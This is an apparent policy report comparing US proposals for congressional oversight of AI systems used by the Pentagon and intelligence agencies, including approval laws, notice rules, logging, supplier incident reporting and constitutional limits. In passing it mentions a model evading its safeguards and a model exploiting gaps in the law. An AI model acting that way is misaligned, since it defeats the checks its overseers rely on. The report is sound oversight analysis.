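Warrants suit the surveillance of people and cables because a warrant can name a target and set an end date. A general-purpose model has no fixed target or end date, since its users can change its task at any time. It may also retain some of the information in its training data after the agency deletes the original. No judge or review body in Britain, the Netherlands or Germany appears to have a general duty to approve such a model before an agency starts using it. British inspectors can ask about a model during a visit, but the agency may already rely on it for much of its work.

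## Proposals for overseeing classified AI

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wants agencies to get approval from the US Congress before using an AI system for the riskiest government work. This would go further than the European reviews, which cover operations but not models. Other proposals would make agencies notify Congress, keep records that outsiders can audit, or buy from companies that must report faults in their models. Several are in bills before Congress, but none was law by early December 2026.

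### Approval before deployment

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, compares the scheme to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate vets only the people at the top because it has no time to vet everyone. But if a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. The procedure would work as follows:

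1. Congress passes a law that lists "Protected Use Cases" and bans AI from them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the United States.
2. The same law exempts some low-risk systems, such as narrow AI tools, and allows agencies to build and test prototypes with a generous budget.
3. The president asks Congress to approve a particular system. The request describes the model, its safeguards, the test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes the agency may make.
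4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law approving the system. It can add an expiry date, or make the approval void if the agency breaks a condition.

The ban remains until Congress completes the last step. Federal employees who wilfully broke it, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe also wants rules that apply to all government AI, but doubts that Congress could anticipate every design choice. Even a model trained to follow the law could exploit gaps in it. For example, a system might combine data that agencies already hold lawfully, find thousands of unnoticed crimes and recommend prosecutions. A government could use it to scrutinise its opponents and ignore its allies. Congress can more easily judge one finished system, including how it behaves where the law is unclear, than write a general rule against such uses.

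Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, has proposed a similar procedure for weapons. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban most autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could ask Congress to allow a specific one. The Senate committee would have 20 days to consider the request, after which any senator could call for a vote. Senate debate would be limited to ten hours, with no amendments allowed. An approval would expire after three years.

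This procedure would be much faster than O'Keefe's, in which 41 senators could normally block the law granting approval. But it would only let Congress accept or reject the Pentagon's request, while O'Keefe wants Congress to bargain over the safeguards.

### Notice to committees

For other risky military uses, such as AI that recommends targets or analyses people inside the United States, Gillibrand's bill relies mainly on notifying Congress. An official of under-secretary rank or higher would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system, reviewed its legality and set up logs. The defence secretary would then notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation. The committees could ask questions but could not block the deployment, and the bill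 sets no penalty for failing to notify.

The defence secretary would choose the approving official, who could be Emil Michael, the under secretary who tried to remove Anthropic's limits.

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2026) would require the director of national intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report every 180 days on new uses of AI that any spy agency was considering for the following year. The report would describe each use, the hardware it needed, its risks, the tests so far and any extra cost. This would give Congress earlier warning than Gillibrand's bill, and might connect a request for chips to a purpose. But an agency that thought of a use and launched it between two reports could argue that it never had to list that use.

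*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting deadline for AI systems that can launch offensive cyber operations without a person approving each attack, if those operations might harm civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising each deployment, the government would have to tell a legislative committee with access to classified information what the system might target and what harm was foreseeable. It would also have to confirm that officials had identified who was responsible and had weighed the harm against the military benefit.

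The committee could then question the technical staff who carried out the review in a closed session and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write a false summary but would struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight.

They also checked whether oversight bodies in six democracies could lawfully receive such a notice. Five of the six can see classified material in general, but the laws granting access often exclude ongoing operations. Australia's committee cannot review particular operations at all. In Britain, the prime minister has to agree that an operation is over before parliament's committee can examine it. Only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive the notice, and only for operations run under intelligence law.

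The US military's cyber operations come under a different law, which requires only a quarterly briefing to the defence committees. By contrast, the Pentagon has 48 hours to report certain missions to kill or capture a particular person. Malik and colleagues suggest changing the cyber law to require a notice for each deployment.

### Logs, alarms and whistleblowers

Both kinds of proposal depend on what officials tell Congress. Forethought's 2026 list of policy ideas adds ways to check how agencies use AI after deploying it. Agencies would log all their use of AI, and the logs would count as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would search for suspicious behaviour and automatically alert an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the FISA court. Forethought also wants to expand the Government Accountability Office's capacity to audit national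 security AI and give whistleblowers more freedom to talk to Congress.

Because this is a list of priorities rather than a draft law, it doesn't specify who would control the logging software or what would happen if an agency refused to install it. A committee would probably be a better recipient for alerts than a court, because federal judges decide cases, and an alert about a model that needed no court order might not belong to any case.

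The alerts could also overwhelm the people who received them. Suppose 1,000 analysts each made 100 requests a day, and the software wrongly flagged one request in a thousand. The outside body would receive 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. The Dutch committee that reviews intelligence operations handled about 4,600 requests in 2025 with 17 staff. Other AI systems could sort the alerts first. Forethought wants auditing tools now being developed for companies to be adapted for classified networks and tested.

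The Senate intelligence bill contains two smaller steps in the same direction. It would require officials to consider rules for logging what AI agents do on intelligence systems, and to review whether agencies can trace each action to the cleared person behind it. The bill would also change the rules for whistleblowers who go directly to the intelligence committees. They must now wait for their agency to tell them how to do so securely, but under the bill they could go ahead if no instructions arrived within seven days.

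A separate House draft would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI failures and protect the soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who report them, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. The protection might not cover someone who objected to an order that a model carried out without failing.

### What suppliers would report

In October 2026 Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a bill about the companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would then have to:

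- describe their security measures and say who has access to their models' weights
- report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that they are material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate

This rule would help the government check private labs. If the Pentagon learned early that a model had evaded its safeguards, for example, it could decide not to install it. The rule would do much less to check the government, because the reports go to the Pentagon and concern the companies' conduct. Gillibrand's June bill has a similar rule but would also require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within seven days, so Congress would learn of a theft within about ten days of its discovery.

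The October bill does not appear to have advanced on its own by early December. Banks told Fox that he had worked on language in the annual defence policy bill that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats, but the final text was still unsettled. A related House proposal from Representative Jackson of Texas, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on the problem.

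The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In mid-October the Senate's version was still the one its committee had approved, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

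### Sharing access and using several suppliers

Some proposals would expand the use of AI outside the executive branch. Forethought wants legislators and judges to use more AI, supported by training, custom tools and technical experts on temporary fellowships. O'Keefe would give Congress its own AI office, with security-cleared staff and secure computers on which members could try the systems agencies wanted to deploy.

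Access to a good AI model would help a congressional committee most when it has too many records to read. If an agency handed over a million pages of logs, the committee could search them itself instead of having to trust the agency's summary. The model would not help with logs the agency withheld. Congress would also need a model about as good as the agency's, and neither proposal gives it a right to one.

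The Pentagon already buys from several suppliers. Vincent reports that in May 2026 it agreed with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks. The Senate intelligence bill would encourage technical standards that work with several companies' models, which should make it easier to switch between them.

Having several suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one company, but it does not protect the public from government misuse of AI. All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use", and if one later objected, the Pentagon could turn to the other seven. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could counter this by organising across companies, with each researcher individually pledging not to work on certain uses. Individual pledges avoid the antitrust problems that an agreement between companies might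 raise. The researchers' skills are scarce enough to give them influence, at least until AI can do their jobs.

Forethought wants a plan ready for dividing control in case the government ever runs a single AI project of its own. The plan might include a board representing several interests, mandatory outside audits, an expiry date, and guarantees that no one company could control the whole system. Officials would probably design such a project in a crisis, when they tend to use whatever plan already exists.

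### One deployment under each proposal

Suppose a military intelligence agency wants to install a new model on its own classified machines. Analysts would use it to combine tips, purchased records and intercepted messages, and identify people in the United States who might be working for a foreign government. The law already requires the agency to keep the intelligence committees informed, but lets it decide much of the detail.

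| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Who would learn it | When | Could it stop the deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's approval scheme | The model, safeguards, test results, users and permitted uses | Congress and its AI office | Before deployment | Yes, unless Congress passes a law approving it |
| Gillibrand's June bill | The purpose, tests, safeguards and responsible officials | Armed services committees | 15 days before, or within 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | It bans much of this analysis, but the committees could not block the rest |
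| Senate intelligence bill | The planned use, hardware, risks and tests | Intelligence committees | Up to a year before | No |
| Malik and colleagues' framework | Nothing, because this is not a cyber attack | Nobody | Never, unless Congress widened the framework | No |
| Forethought's list | Logs, alerts and audit findings | A committee or court, and government auditors | After use begins | Not directly |
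| Banks and Gillibrand's October bill | Faults and security breaches at the supplier | The Pentagon | 72 hours to seven days after discovery | Only if the Pentagon chose to |
| Shared access | What a comparable model can do | Congress and the courts | Whenever they obtain one | No |
| Several suppliers | Nothing | Nobody | Never | No |

O'Keefe lists domestic intelligence analysis as a candidate for protection, so the agency would probably need a new law. The main uncertainty is when testing ends. If analysts tried a prototype on real Americans' records for a year, the agency could call it a test, although for the people in those records it would differ little from actual use. O'Keefe accepts that Congress would have to define testing carefully but thinks this is manageable.

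A bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to track Americans in the United States, map their contacts, give them risk scores or put them on watchlists. In *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026), her office describes this as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. An exception allows counterintelligence work against a specific, credible threat to the Pentagon's people, facilities or operations. The Pentagon could therefore use AI to look for a spy at a particular base, but not to search the whole population for possible spies.

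The ban would apply only to the Pentagon, so the FBI could run the same search. The notice rule covers only the first deployment of a "category" of application, so an agency that already did such work with an older model might not have to report a much more capable replacement.

### Delay, leaks and rubber-stamping

Any rule that requires permission could leave the government without a useful tool in an emergency. O'Keefe's proposal would let agencies keep testing, and would allow security fixes and other minor changes without a new vote, but it has no emergency exception. Gillibrand's allowance for late notice and Malik and colleagues' 72-hour deadline avoid this problem by letting the agency act first. Forethought acknowledges that some rules could slow adoption and prefers rules that do little harm to a democracy's ability to compete with its rivals.

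Wider briefings also make leaks more likely. Malik and colleagues would give committees conclusions but not the underlying evidence, and would follow Canada in letting a minister postpone a review during an operation. The minister would have to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ended. This rule works for a single cyber attack, but an agency may use an analysis model indefinitely, so the minister could keep postponing the model's review.

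Secrecy is a more basic problem for O'Keefe's hope that approval will bring public oversight. A law approving a secret system might have to put the details in a classified annex, as intelligence spending laws already do. Most legislators would probably vote without studying the annex, and the public would learn little more than that a system existed.

The objection that O'Keefe takes most seriously is that Congress is too gridlocked and has too little expertise to judge AI systems. O'Keefe replies that letting the executive automate itself without closer oversight would be disastrous, and points out that early Congresses decided even the size of soldiers' daily rations. The new AI office would supply the expertise. It would resemble the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995, but would have separate staff for each party.

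Separate expert staff for each party would make it harder for Congress to approve systems without scrutiny. If the president's party controlled both chambers, it could still approve almost anything, but the minority's own experts would read the proposal. Gridlock is harder to fix, because a Congress that cannot agree on a routine defence bill might also fail to approve a harmless system, which would give agencies a strong reason to look for loopholes.

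### Whether Congress may require its approval

Congress cannot give one of its committees a veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber overrule the executive's decision not to deport someone. It held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill in both chambers and presenting it to the president. A rule that allowed the agency's model unless the intelligence committees objected would almost certainly fail this test.

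O'Keefe's scheme passes it because both the ban and each approval would be ordinary laws. Gillibrand's procedure for weapons passes for the same reason. Congress could instead allow systems by default and vote to reject particular ones, but the president could veto each rejection. In 2019, for example, Trump vetoed Congress's resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate could not override him. Under a default ban, the president would need Congress's agreement.

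The ban would be difficult to pass because a president would have to sign a law limiting presidential power, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override a veto. Forethought suggests putting the ban in the annual defence and intelligence bills, which presidents are reluctant to veto, and expects scandals to create more chances to pass it. Democratic control of the House from January gives that chamber more reason to try.

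A president might also argue that the ban interferes with the powers of the commander-in-chief. In the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. Courts have often used his reasoning since. His reasoning favours Congress on domestic intelligence, which Congress has regulated since the 1970s. The president's case would be stronger for a system that directed troops in battle. A notice requirement is legally safer than a ban because it leaves the decision with the president.

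### If the executive ignores the rules

O'Keefe's default ban would make it easier for staff to report an administration that breaks the rules. An analyst who suspected that a system was illegal would only need to find out whether Congress had approved it, without having to challenge the agency's legal opinion. A complaint that Congress had not approved the system would be hard to dismiss as a policy disagreement. Under a notice rule, staff might reasonably assume that somebody had told the committees.

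The penalties are less reliable. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon anyone it charged. O'Keefe models them on the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money that Congress has not provided, but nobody is known to have been convicted under it.

Suppliers may still be cautious, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, which is longer than a presidential term. However, in 2008 Congress protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance, so a supplier might expect similar treatment. An agency that trained its own model or copied an openly published one would have no supplier to deter.

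Malik and colleagues recognise that an executive could avoid their framework by never making the internal finding that triggers a notice. They would therefore make the authorisation trigger the duty to give notice, and add a separate duty to report when no notice is given. This removes an excuse, but an administration willing to conceal the authorisation could ignore both duties.

Logs offer better protection if an outside body automatically receives copies, because that body would see a gap if the agency switched off the logging. As with cryptographic proofs, though, the outside body would not detect a second model running on an unlisted machine.

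A president could also use a secret legal opinion to set any of these laws aside, as happened with surveillance law in 2001. Congress could respond by cutting off funding, but a model already on government machines would cost little to keep running, and the agency could pay for it from its ordinary budget.
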